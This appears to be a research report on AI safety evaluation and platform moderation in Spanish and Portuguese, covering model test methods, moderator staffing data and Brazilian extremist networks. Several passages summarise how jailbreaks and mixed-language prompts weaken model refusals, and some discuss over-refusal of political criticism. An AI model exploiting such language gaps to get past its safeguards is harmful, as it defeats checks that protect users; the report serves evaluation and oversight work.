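OpenAI has a method that could measure safety in Portuguese as people in Brazil write it. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. Sol wrote a new version of the last answer in each conversation, and an automated system labelled the new answers. OpenAI sampled the conversations uniformly, so Portuguese and Spanish should appear roughly in proportion to their use.

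From this simulation, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's answers would violate its harassment policy. If Sol answered all of Brazil's daily ChatGPT messages, about 215 million, and violated the policy at the predicted worldwide rate, it would produce about 18,500 violating answers a day before any filtering. If the rate were 50% higher in Portuguese, there would be about 9,000 more a day, but the worldwide rate might barely change.

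Harmful answers are so rare in ordinary use that estimating a separate rate for Portuguese would require a large sample. If the rate were 8.6 violations per 100,000 answers, OpenAI would need about 580,000 Portuguese answers to expect 50 violations, and the estimate would still be uncertain by more than a quarter in either direction. That sample is less than 0.3% of a day's messages from Brazil, so the main obstacles would be computing costs and checking the automated labels.

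The simulation also leaves out conversations with images or other media. This is a bigger omission for countries like Brazil and Colombia, where such messages are more common than they are worldwide.

OpenAI's other main test of disallowed content uses examples from real traffic, chosen because earlier models handled them badly. Its jailbreak test uses attacks from the company's own red-teaming, in which the attacker adapts over several turns. Neither test's description mentions languages. If OpenAI's staff wrote most of the jailbreaks in English, the results would be a poor guide to how the models handle jailbreaks in Spanish, because the academic studies found that the same attacks performed differently in the two languages.

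### Filters

Both companies test the model without most of the safeguards around it. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out the kind of safeguard where researchers found the widest gap in Portuguese, which was in the word list for AI tutors.

For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal numbers while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer. They focus on sensitive domains such as biology and cybersecurity. These classifiers don't depend on a list of English words, so they should carry over to Spanish better than the tutors' filter did. However, Wang and colleagues found that open-weight models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, so the classifiers may still lose some accuracy. To show how well they work in Latin America, OpenAI would have to publish how often they miss attacks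 and raise false alarms in each language.

### Knowledge scores cover more languages

Anthropic's tests of knowledge cover six times as many languages as its tests of refusals. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on GMMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages, including Spanish and Portuguese. The system card with this result also includes MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, but no similar test for Latin America. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 adds a third multilingual test, INCLUDE, which takes questions from local exams around the world.

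An average over 42 languages, like an average over seven, can partly conceal a weak score in one language. OpenAI has sometimes given more detail. Its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* lists scores for each language in twelve columns of results. Spanish scores range from 75.0 to 85.9 and Portuguese scores from 73.3 to 85.3, with Spanish slightly ahead in every column. In the column where Spanish scores 75.0, Swahili scores only 46.2.

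The languages match those of MMMLU, so these are probably knowledge scores. To measure what models know, OpenAI paid professional translators to put thousands of MMMLU exam questions into the region's own language varieties, Latin American Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models are open-weight guard models that classify content according to a policy the user supplies. Their scores are of limited use to the people most likely to want them. For example, a Brazilian marketplace that wants to catch fake Pix notices can see from the scores that the models understand Portuguese fairly well, but not how many of the notices they would miss.

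### Political criticism

Refusing to criticize a politician is a form of over-refusal that may vary by country. Anthropic tests political balance with 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides on 150 topics. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has looser safeguards. On the API, it refused 2.1% of the prompts, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. The card doesn't break the refusals down by country.

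The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested chatbots on political criticism in July 2026 and included Chile. Testing by country can show whether a chatbot will write satire about an American president but not a Chilean one, a difference that a single refusal rate for all countries would hide.

Language could matter as well as country. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on deference to governments in local languages. A model might learn to be cautious about a government from text in that country's language, especially where the state controls the press. This is less likely in Spanish, because about twenty countries write in it and critics of one government can publish in another country.

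### Government institutes and academic research

Government AI safety institutes have not filled the gap. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the joint test from January 2026, found slightly weaker safeguards outside English. It covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, but not Spanish or Portuguese. Singapore's institute led the work with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, and no Latin American country took part.

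The participants tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Most of the languages are spoken in the participating countries, which may explain why the list includes Kiswahili but not Spanish. The EU could have proposed Spanish or Portuguese, but a European translation would have left out Latin American vocabulary and institutions.

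Academic research has had a similar bias toward English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. Even languages with plenty of digital text received little attention. Researchers rarely studied a non-English language on its own, and many who worked only in English didn't say so.

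When a language appears only as one row in a multilingual table, its slang, regional varieties and local frauds get little scrutiny. Testing in Spanish and Portuguese has improved since the period of the review. Nearly all the available measurements for the two languages date from 2025 or 2026, and some, such as the Appen study of Mexican Spanish and MiJaBench in Brazil, examine one language closely. Researchers outside the big AI companies did most of this work, usually after the models had been released.

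### Developers in the region

Latin American developers don't always publish safety results, though they have an obvious reason to test in Spanish and Portuguese. Latam-GPT, an open model coordinated by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), is the best-known attempt to build a language model for the region. A 2026 survey of the field found no systematic safety evaluation of it.

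Testing matters more for an open model than for a chatbot on a company's own servers, because account bans and the developer's filters don't cover downloaded copies. If Latam-GPT knows more than other models about the region's banks, agencies and slang, it may also write more convincing fraudulent notices when its refusals fail. The same knowledge could help it recognize local fraud, so its safety is hard to predict without testing.

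In Brazil, the developers of Manacá-1B-Instruct-2 published its safety scores, but outside researchers, da Silva and Westphall, reported the very different failure rates of Sabiá-3 and Sagui 7B. A public agency choosing between Portuguese-language models may therefore need to run its own safety test or find someone else's.

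## How many people moderate Spanish and Portuguese content, and does it matter?

The number of moderators varies widely between platforms. In mid-2024, X had 15 moderators whose primary language was Spanish and five whose primary language was Portuguese. Meta listed 2,961 Spanish speakers and 1,923 Portuguese speakers for the second half of 2025. Having as few moderators as X probably leaves more hate and fraud online. But the best audit of outcomes found too few hateful posts to establish a difference between the languages, and moderation was poor in English too.

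### Moderators per post

The number of moderators working in a language means little without knowing how much people post in it. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025), whose lead author is the Oxford researcher Manuel Tonneau, compared the two for several large platforms. The moderator counts come from reports that platforms published between mid-2023 and autumn 2024 under the Digital Services Act (DSA). To estimate how much people post in each language, the researchers used a full day of tweets from September 2022 (375 million) for X and a random sample of about 26,000 videos for YouTube.

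They then compared each language with English:

R = (moderators in the language / posts in the language) ÷ (English moderators / English posts)

On X, Portuguese had about 9% as many moderators per post as English, and Spanish had about 7%. The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reports that English had 27 moderators per million daily posts, which implies about 2.4 for Portuguese and 1.9 for Spanish.

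The number of moderators for a language can be far out of proportion to the number of posts. X had about the same number of moderators for Italian and Bulgarian, but 78 times as many posts in Italian, so Italian had about 1.3% as many moderators per post. Bulgarian even had more moderators per post than English, although one person can't cover nights and weekends. A high ratio in a small language may only mean that the company hired the minimum.

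The absolute numbers are less reliable than the ratios. The Media Leader reports one moderator for 92,000 Bulgarian tweets a day. That is about 11 moderators per million daily tweets, which is fewer than English had, not more. Averaging headcounts over several reports may explain some of the mismatch.

YouTube had more moderators per video in most EU languages than in English, but not in Spanish or Portuguese. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 55% of the English allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on X.

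A platform could reasonably argue that it should allocate moderators by the number of harmful posts rather than all posts. A later study of the same day of tweets allows a rough estimate for X on that basis. In random samples of 30,000 tweets per language, native speakers found 58 hateful tweets in English, 97 in Spanish and 32 in Portuguese. At those rates, X would have about 4% as many moderators per hateful tweet in Spanish as in English, and about 16% as many in Portuguese. Compared with counting all tweets, this narrows the gap with English for Portuguese but widens it for Spanish.

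### What the headcounts include

Very large platforms must update these figures at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The figures may leave out moderators in Mexico City or São Paulo who don't handle European posts. If so, comparing the headcount with posts worldwide will make Spanish and Portuguese look worse staffed than they are.

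This is less of a problem for X. Its *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024 covers a team of 1,275 people who work on cases from around the world, 1,117 of whom have English as their primary language. Including the 41 who speak Spanish as a secondary language and the 22 who speak Portuguese as one, up to 56 could review a post in Spanish and 27 could review one in Portuguese. X hires according to the languages most common in the reports its moderators review. But people who never get a response may stop reporting, which would make their language appear to need fewer moderators.

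Meta's Spanish and Portuguese moderation teams look large mainly because so many people speak those languages. Meta's figures come from *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's study of the reports that platforms published in February 2026. Facebook and Instagram share their moderators. If all 1,923 Portuguese-speaking moderators worked on posts from Portugal, there would be about 175 for every million inhabitants, while Denmark has about six for every million Danish users. Most of them must therefore work on posts from Brazil. Brazil and Portugal together have about nine Portuguese-speaking moderators per million people. There are about six Spanish-speaking moderators per million native speakers worldwide.

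This reading fits Meta's and TikTok's first reports. Both companies noted that staff outside the EU add expertise in languages such as Spanish and Portuguese, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023).

TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024 (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). That total covers all languages, and it can't be used to estimate how many people review Brazilian or Colombian videos.

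None of these counts breaks moderators down by regional variety of Spanish or Portuguese. A moderator from Madrid may not recognize *bolita* as a slur, and one from Lisbon may miss the criminal sense of *laranja*.

The disclosures also contain mistakes. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first standardized reports from eight platforms against the EU's database of individual moderation decisions. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. In X's 2024 report, the table of moderators by years of experience adds up to 1,329 people, 54 more than the stated team size.

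### What happened to hateful posts and scams

More moderators help only if they lead to better decisions. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) measured moderation results on Twitter (now X). The researchers took random samples of tweets posted on one day in September 2022, and three native speakers labelled each tweet using Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

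| Outcome after five months | English | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets removed | 15 of 58 (26%) | 17 of 97 (18%) | 3 of 32 (9%) |
| Users suspended, among those who posted hate | 12.1% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| Users suspended, among all others | 10.6% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Scam tweets removed | 20 of 39 | 0 of 8 | 36 of 42 |
| Adult tweets removed | 29 of 96 | 30 of 148 | 26 of 128 |

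The languages rank in the order the staffing figures would predict, with English first, but the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between English and Spanish runs from about −5 to +22 percentage points, and the Portuguese sample had only 32 hateful tweets. The researchers' test could detect only differences of roughly 18 points or more. "Removed" also includes tweets that users deleted themselves, so the company's removal rates were probably lower in all three languages.

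The suspension figures are another reason to doubt a simple language gap. Twitter suspended fewer accounts of every kind in Spanish and Portuguese than in English. In Spanish, users who had posted hate were about three times as likely to be suspended as other users, while in English the two groups hardly differed. The Spanish result is weak evidence because it is based on six suspended accounts, but it doesn't suggest that Twitter ignored hate more in Spanish than in English.

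The German figures suggest that having more moderators doesn't guarantee that more hate speech is removed. In X's later disclosures, German was one of only two languages with more moderators per post than English, and a German law at the time of the tweets threatened fines over illegal content. Twitter still removed just 12 of 74 hateful German tweets, or 16%, a slightly smaller share than in Spanish. The comparison is loose because the staffing figures date from a year or more after the tweets, when the company had a different owner. But across all eight languages in the study, hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to disappear than harmless ones, so the most likely explanation is that Twitter gave hate speech a low priority everywhere.

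The results for scams were quite different. Twitter removed 86% of the Portuguese scam tweets, compared with 51% of the English ones. A few networks of automated accounts may have posted many of the 42 Portuguese tweets. If so, a few decisions would explain most of the result. In all languages combined, 78 of the 83 removed scam tweets disappeared because Twitter had suspended the account. Much of the evidence for such suspensions, as for bans on chatbot accounts, has little to do with language. Twitter removed none of the eight Spanish scam tweets, but that is a very small sample, and the Spanish annotators often disagreed about what counted as a scam.

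The fraudster in Recife is less likely to have his account suspended if he posts his fake central bank notice once, from an old account. Someone then has to report the notice, and someone at the company has to act on the report.

### Reports from users and mistaken decisions

In the EU, Facebook took 9 moderation actions for every 100 items that users reported as illegal in the second half of 2025, according to the Danish centre. Instagram took 19, YouTube 53 and X 64. Facebook's rate was lower still, at three per 100, for reports from trusted flaggers, organizations whose notices get priority under the DSA, although many of those reports concerned fraud.

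X has far fewer moderators who speak Spanish and Portuguese than Meta, but it acted on reports much more often. Users of the two platforms may report different things, and a report of something legal should lead to no action. Still, the comparison is another reason not to treat the number of moderators as a measure of protection. The figures cover the whole EU, and users in Brazil and Mexico may get a better or worse response.

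The Oversight Board has examined several of Meta's mistakes in the region. In 2020, Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples. The system missed the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" on the picture. In 2021, the Board overturned the removal of a video of Colombian protesters calling their president *marica*. The word was on Meta's list of slurs and can be homophobic, but many Colombians also use it casually between friends.

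In a contrasting case from early January 2023, days before rioters attacked government buildings in Brasília, a Facebook user posted a video of a Brazilian general urging people to go to Congress and the Supreme Court. Several moderators reviewed it after complaints and left it up. Meta told the Board that these moderators worked in Europe but were fluent in Portuguese and had the cultural knowledge to review Brazilian content. More Portuguese speakers alone might therefore not have helped, but clearer instructions about the political situation or reviewers living in Brazil might have.

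The Board chooses unusual cases, so they cannot show how often such mistakes happen. But they show that errors in the region include both removing posts that should stay up and leaving up posts that should be removed, and that hiring more people would fix only some of these errors.

### Can software replace moderators?

Platforms mainly respond to criticism of their staffing by saying that software now does most of the moderation. TikTok's systems acted without human review on 93.8% of the violating content it dealt with in a period ending in December 2025, and the company confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions as correct (Social Media Today). At that error rate, 100 million automated removals would include 2.4 million mistakes. More importantly, neither percentage includes harmful posts that the software failed to detect. Both also combine all languages, whereas the standardized DSA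 reports give accuracy by language, at least for Europe.

Independent results for hate speech are much worse, but they aren't better in English. Tonneau and colleagues ran several publicly available classifiers on their labelled tweets. Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool, did best in all three languages. They measured its average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks hateful tweets above harmless ones. A perfect score is 1.

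| Language | Share of tweets that are hateful | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.19% | 0.11 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.21 |

Hateful tweets are harder to detect when they are rarer, so their higher share in Spanish may explain part of the better Spanish score. That can't explain the Portuguese result, because hateful tweets were rarer in Portuguese than in English. Perhaps hate in the Spanish and Portuguese samples was more explicit. The exact scores are uncertain because there were so few hateful tweets, but they give no sign that detection software fails in these languages because developers built it for English.

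All three scores are too low for software to moderate without human review, because any threshold would either remove many harmless posts or let much of the hate through. The most common false alarms were rude tweets that did not attack a protected group. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which caught most hateful tweets only by flagging far more harmless ones.

Software is much better at sorting. On average across the eight languages, half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so moderators could start there. How much they would catch depends on how many tweets they can read:

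tweets reviewed per day = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet

The researchers assumed that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, that three people review each tweet, and that moderators spend 31% of their effort on hate speech. X's first DSA report listed 20 people with Spanish as their primary language, according to the Daily Dot. The equivalent of about six of them would work full-time on hate speech, and they could review about 1,650 tweets a day. If only one person reviewed each tweet, at 200 tweets an hour, they could review nearly 10,000 a day, which is still tiny for a language as widely spoken as Spanish.

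In the simulation, X's reported staff would have prevented a meaningful share of users' exposure to hate in English, French and German, while Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic remained "effectively unmoderated". This is the strongest evidence that the number of moderators matters, but it estimates what a platform could do if moderators saw hateful tweets soon after posting and always judged them correctly. The removal rates show what Twitter did, and the German rate suggests that a company can have enough moderators and still leave most of the hate online.

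Some review doesn't depend on language. DFRLab found that Google, Meta and TikTok all made this point in their first DSA reports, noting that some moderators handle nudity, spam or photographs. The Portuguese scam removals support it. But the Brazilian breast cancer post was also a photograph, and the system needed to read Portuguese to interpret it. Likewise, only the text shows that a notice with the central bank's logo is fake.

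*Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions in the EU, links automation to faster and more uniform enforcement. Platforms don't have to record the language of the posts they moderate in the EU database that the study used, which limits its use for comparing removal times in Spanish and English.

The platforms also report their decisions late. In the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues found a median delay of 30.9 days between X's decisions and their arrival in the database, and 17.6 days for TikTok. These delays are in reporting decisions, not in taking down posts, but they make it harder for outsiders to notice when moderation in one language slows down.

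### Regional varieties and Indigenous languages

The Perspective API scores don't separate regional varieties, but the human labels offer an indirect clue. Agreement among the three annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.36 for Spanish and 0.38 for Portuguese, the lowest of the eight languages. Agreement on English tweets was 0.42 when they came from anywhere, but 0.64 when they all came from the United States and 0.63 when they all came from India.

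The researchers had tried to recruit annotators from different countries for each language. An Argentine and a Mexican may well disagree about whether an insult attacks a group or is ordinary rudeness, the distinction the software gets wrong most often. Turkish and German, each centered on one country, had agreement above 0.6. Indonesian is also centered on one country but had agreement of only 0.43, so regional variety is probably not the whole explanation. Still, if educated native speakers disagree this often, a moderation team hired for "Spanish" will too, and the decision on a Chilean post may depend on who reviews it.

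Sorting posts by country before review would help and would require no new staff, but it would be imperfect. Only about a quarter of the Twitter users in the study had given a location that the researchers could match to a country. Platforms have better information, such as IP addresses, but many Venezuelans live in Colombia or Peru and write as they did at home.

Most platforms publish moderator numbers only for official EU languages, so nobody outside the companies can tell how many moderators work in Indigenous languages, or whether Facebook has any who speak Quechua. A moderator who reads Spanish but not Quechua will understand only part of a message that mixes the two, and may miss a threat written in Quechua.

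The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, studied the moderation of Quechua in 2025 as one of four low-resource languages. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, it found that local researchers have already filled some of the gaps by collecting data sets for particular dialects with their communities and persuading students and friends to label them. But many of these researchers feel that technology companies neither consult them nor use their work. This is more hopeful than a complete lack of data, since a platform could start by paying the people who already do this work.

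*Think Outside the Data* (2025) describes companies both missing incitement to violence and removing harmless posts in low-resource languages. It adds that companies rely heavily on text, such as captions, even when they moderate video. This approach is poorly suited to a language that many people speak much more often than they write.

### Cuts since 2025, and what moderators earn

Several platforms have reduced their moderation. X started early, cutting its team by almost 20% between its first and second DSA reports. The European Commission demanded an explanation for the cut (EUbusiness, *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation*). The number of X moderators whose primary language is Spanish fell from 20 in the first report to 15 in 2024. TikTok has shifted moderation work to AI, although it added 64 moderators in the EU in the first half of 2026.

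Meta changed its rules as well as how much effort it puts into moderation. In early 2025 it began to allow more derogatory language, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*. The amount of moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during that year, according to a Digitalt Ansvar analysis that the Danish centre cites. Some of the posts Meta now leaves up are ones it would previously have removed by mistake, since the company acknowledged in late 2024 that it was removing too much. Corrected mistakes alone can't easily explain such a large fall, but the total doesn't show how much of the content Meta stopped removing was harmful.

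Latin America got only some of these changes at first. In January 2025, Meta told the Brazilian attorney general's office that it was ending its fact-checking program only in the United States for the time being, but that its looser rules on hateful conduct already applied in Brazil. Brazilian fact-checkers could therefore still label a false story about immigrants, but Meta now allowed some insults against them. Hiring more Portuguese-speaking moderators would not change that, because moderators have to apply Meta's rules.

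Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to hiring. Tonneau and colleagues estimated hourly wages by adjusting a US rate of $20 for local prices, which gives $10.94 in Mexico and $9.60 in Brazil. At 2,920 hours a year for a position staffed eight hours every day, 100 more positions in each language would cost about $6 million a year in wages, excluding managers, training and offices. This is around 0.1% of Twitter's 2021 revenue.

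Actual pay can be far lower than these modelled wages. In 2022, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that moderators in Colombia who reviewed TikTok videos for a contractor earned about $10 a day and that the material distressed them. X says that its moderators have access to counselling and take part in sessions on trauma. About a third of X's moderators had been in their current role for less than a year in 2024. Moderators need time to learn which words are slurs in Santiago and which are jokes, so a company with high turnover may keep the same headcount and still never build up the local knowledge it needs.

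## Which extremist networks operate online in the region, and do they use AI?

The best-documented extremist networks in Latin America are Brazilian. They include neo-Nazi cells and bands, fans of school attackers, groups that coerce minors, and the much looser movement that stormed government buildings in Brasília in January 2023. They use Telegram, WhatsApp, Discord, TikTok and music streaming services, and much of their material is in English and comes from abroad. How much they use AI is unclear. Some of their videos seem to contain machine translation, but police don't mention a chatbot in their descriptions of the most serious recent plot.

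### Neo-Nazi groups in Brazil and its neighbors

Brazil had 72 neo-Nazi cells in 2015 and 1,117 in 2022. The foreign ministry gave these figures in an assessment it sent to Brazil's UN mission in April 2025, according to Revista Liberta's *Células neonazistas no Brasil cresceram sob Bolsonaro* (2026). Its source was Adriana Dias, an anthropologist who monitored the groups for years. Her death in January 2023 probably explains why the assessment has no newer count. Brazil's national human rights council has since set up an observatory to map the cells, as Jornal de Brasília's *CNDH alerta para avanço do discurso de ódio e do neonazismo* (2026) reported in July.

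Most of the cells must be small, since another survey in the same diagnosis estimated that there were 530 of them with up to 10,000 people in all, an average of at most about 19 each. Some of the growth may come from easier counting, because groups that once met in private now leave traces online.

Police figures also show an increase, but they don't form a single series. The Federal Police opened 159 investigations into Nazi propaganda between January 2019 and November 2020, more than in the previous 15 years. *Terrorgram and Youth Radicalisation* (Schurig, 2024) reports 129 new cases in 2023, up 279% from the year before, which implies about 34 in 2022. Its total for January 2021 to February 2024 is 177, which leaves only 14 for all of 2021 and the first weeks of 2024. Such a sharp drop after 2020 is hard to believe, and Schurig counted only propaganda on social media, so the two sources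 probably use different definitions.

Researchers at Stop Hate Brasil, which tracks extremism, spent seven months cataloguing Brazilian bands in National Socialist black metal, a neo-Nazi branch of heavy metal. They found 125 bands and more than 650 albums, according to Monteiro (2026), in *Relatório identifica uma banda neonazista de Black Metal em Goiás*. São Paulo had 45 of the bands and Paraná 11. The researchers couldn't establish where another 48 came from, partly because many use pseudonyms or names in foreign languages. The same people often play in several bands, some for more than thirty years, so there are probably far fewer active musicians than the number of bands suggests.

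The bands had also taken part in more than 140 joint releases with partners from 35 countries. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, says such albums, shared concerts and mutual promotion link the bands to groups in Europe and North America. Spotify, YouTube, Amazon Music, Deezer and Apple Music all carried music by Brazilian or foreign bands in the scene. A streaming service that checked only Portuguese lyrics would miss much of this music.

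Coded messages are also common, using symbols and phrases that members recognize but that look harmless to other people. The Brazilian government reports that extremist groups are replacing explicit language with talk about patriotism and defending the nation. An AI model can easily recognize a request for a song praising Hitler in any language it knows well, but a request for a song about defending the homeland is far more likely to come from a football fan or a schoolteacher than from a neo-Nazi. A model that refused all such requests would mostly be refusing legitimate users.

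The Brazilian figures are a poor guide to the rest of the Southern Cone. DAIA, Argentina's main Jewish organization, publishes a yearly count of antisemitic incidents, but many of the people responsible belong to no group. The man who tried to shoot then-Vice-President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner in 2022 had a neo-Nazi symbol tattooed on his arm, but the case against him did not concern a neo-Nazi organization.

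### Fans of school attackers and groups that coerce minors

The online fans of school attackers are younger and much less organized than the members of most neo-Nazi groups. They call themselves part of the "true crime community" and make "fancams", admiring video edits like those pop fans make about singers. Schurig tracked 112 TikTok profiles and more than thirty hashtags, and found that videos glorifying killers had over 344 million views. Hashtags about murderers in general accounted for 251 million, those about school attackers for 77 million, and those about white supremacists for 14.9 million, or about 4%. Many of these fans may therefore care more about notoriety than ideology.

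The view counts also combine content in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian, and one teenager can add hundreds of views, so they don't show how many Brazilians take part. Material crosses between languages. Russian-language videos celebrated Brazilian attackers and showed local teenagers speaking Portuguese. In August 2024, Brazilian Telegram groups shared material about a knife attack in Turkey, including an English translation of the attacker's Turkish manifesto.

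Some groups go further and coerce minors directly. A member typically befriends a child on a game or chat platform, obtains an intimate picture or a secret, and uses it to demand more pictures, self-harm or cruelty to animals, sometimes before a live audience. The network known as 764, which began in the United States, is the best-known international example. In Brazil, many known cases involve Discord. Police in Rio de Janeiro investigated one Discord group after its members streamed an arson attack on a homeless man in February 2025. That May, the same force said that it had stopped a plan to bomb a Lady Gaga concert on Copacabana beach, and that the suspects had drawn teenagers into violence through online challenges and coded language.

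Text filters may have nothing to scan in live voice and video until somebody saves a recording, and victims are often too frightened to report what is happening. Better text moderation in Portuguese would therefore help only in the earlier stages, when a member is still recruiting or threatening a child in writing.

### The movement behind 8 January and misogynist communities

On 8 January 2023, thousands of supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, who had lost the presidential election, stormed Brazil's Congress, Supreme Court and presidential palace. Most of them had no connection to neo-Nazi cells. They had organized openly for weeks on Telegram, WhatsApp and other platforms, but some invitations used a code name, *Festa da Selma* ("Selma's party"). The name was a pun on *selva* ("jungle"), a greeting in the Brazilian army. An accurate English translation would lose the pun and look like a birthday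 invitation.

*The Dark Side of the Telegram*, a study of Brazilian political and extremist groups from 2020 to 2024, describes how the wider movement grew. Its members created groups steadily until January 2021, then much faster for a year as opposition to vaccines spread. In 2022 and 2023, new groups kept appearing while court orders and moderation closed others. After the attack on Brasília, extremist groups, including misogynist, racist and neo-Nazi ones, made a strong comeback.

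The misogynist groups borrow heavily from English, using terms such as *incel* (short for "involuntary celibate") and *redpill* (a man who believes he has seen through feminism) untranslated in both Spanish and Portuguese. Most men who use these words never attack anyone, and *incel* is also an everyday insult. But in September 2025, a 19-year-old student killed a classmate at a public high school in Mexico City after reportedly posting in incel groups on social media.

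These extremist circles overlap. According to Schuch (2026), in *Polícia faz ofensiva contra grupos suspeitos de planejar ataque em Brasília*, the people Brazilian police searched in August 2026 over an alleged election plot had spread neo-Nazi, antisemitic and misogynist content in the same Telegram communities. A test set that puts each ideology in a separate category would miss such combinations.

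Borrowed English may make some of this content easier for AI models to recognize. In the mixed-language test by Zhou and colleagues, refusals weakened mainly when the harmful act was described in Spanish. This is weak evidence that a local code like *Festa da Selma* is more likely to get past a safeguard than an imported term like *incel*.

### The Brazilian link to Terrorgram

Terrorgram was a network of Telegram channels that promoted white supremacist terrorism. Its members were accelerationists, who want to hasten the collapse of society through violence. On 13 January 2025, the United States announced that it had designated the group's core, the Terrorgram Collective, and three of its leaders as terrorists.

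One of the three is Brazilian. The US State Department's notice, *Specially Designated Global Terrorist Designations of The Terrorgram Collective* (2025), names them but doesn't give their nationalities. *Why the Terrorgram Collective Designation Matters* (Clarke, Carmichael and Hughes, 2025) identifies them as a Brazilian, a Croatian and a South African. News Americas (2025) adds that the Brazilian lived in Brazil and was one of the network's administrators. Terrorgram also had readers in Brazil.

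One of those readers may have been the 16-year-old who killed four people in attacks on two schools in Aracruz, Espírito Santo, in November 2022. According to Schurig, the Federal Police attributed his radicalization to Telegram and Terrorgram channels. Raw Story's *The Hard Reset* reports that a member of the network posted an image of the attack on a popular channel two days later. The post shows that Terrorgram celebrated the attack, but not that anyone in the network gave the boy instructions.

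ProPublica and the documentary series Frontline linked 35 crimes around the world, including bomb plots, stabbings and shootings, to Terrorgram. They counted a case if the person involved had posted in the network's chats, followed its accounts, or belonged to an organized group whose leaders took part. Someone who only followed an account may have been inspired mostly by other sources, so the count is a better indication of the network's reach than of its influence.

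In 2023, at least a year before the American announcement, the researcher Michele Prado gave Brazil's intelligence agency and justice ministry a report identifying channels linked to the Brazilian leader. Prado is also one of the two people who catalogued the neo-Nazi bands. Much of the public knowledge about these networks comes from a handful of Brazilians, mainly Dias, Prado and Schurig, so a platform or AI company that wants to understand the networks has few people to ask.

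Clarke and colleagues explain that the designation blocks any assets the group has under US jurisdiction and lets American prosecutors pursue its members for sanctions violations. It has no direct legal force in Brazil, but it can affect what Brazilians see online because Meta and some other platforms use US terrorist lists to decide which organizations to ban.

### Cartel recruitment

Cartels also recruit on social media, but they want workers and profits, whereas extremist networks want converts. The same person can be involved in both, and prison gangs sometimes adopt racist ideas. Brazil's diagnosis warns of white supremacist organizations growing inside prisons. Still, treating cartels and extremist networks as one problem would hide how differently they recruit.

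Mexican cartels often post job offers on TikTok and Facebook, promising good pay for work as a guard or driver. In March 2025, people searching for missing relatives drew attention to a ranch in Jalisco. Mexican officials said a cartel had trained recruits there, some of them lured by false job offers online. Some cartel videos show off money and weapons and use emoji in place of the cartel's name.

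The job offers are especially hard for an AI model to refuse because a request for an advertisement seeking young men as security guards, with housing and no experience necessary, is usually legitimate. As with the fake central bank notice, the harm depends on facts outside the text. A platform can more easily notice the fraud because it can see when the same account has posted forty such offers for companies that don't exist.

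In May 2026, the US State Department announced that it was designating Brazil's two most powerful criminal organizations, the PCC and Comando Vermelho, as terrorist organizations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Terra's *Diretor-geral da PF vê como ‘equívoco’ classificação de facções criminosas como terroristas* (2026) reported that the head of Brazil's Federal Police called this a mistake. The designation could lead platforms that rely on the US lists to adopt stricter rules on content about both groups. It would also increase the risk of mistaken removals, because journalists, musicians and residents of the neighborhoods the groups control often mention them.

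### What enforcement has achieved

Brazilian authorities have acted often, but they usually report arrests and searches, which measure effort better than effect.

| Date | Action | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Court suspends Telegram | Appeals court lifts the suspension after three days |
| First half of 2023 | Police respond to school attacks | 2,830 ongoing investigations and more than 380 arrests by June |
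| May 2025 | Rio police act on alleged concert plot | One man arrested and one teenager detained |
| June 2026 | Prosecutors in Santa Catarina charge a neo-Nazi organization | 14 people charged |
| August 2026 | Brasília police act on alleged election plot | Eight searches in five states |
| September 2026 | Federal Police target online Nazi propaganda | Searches in four towns in Rio Grande do Sul |
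| November 2026 | Court sentences the leader of a neo-Nazi band | 11 years and 7 months in prison |

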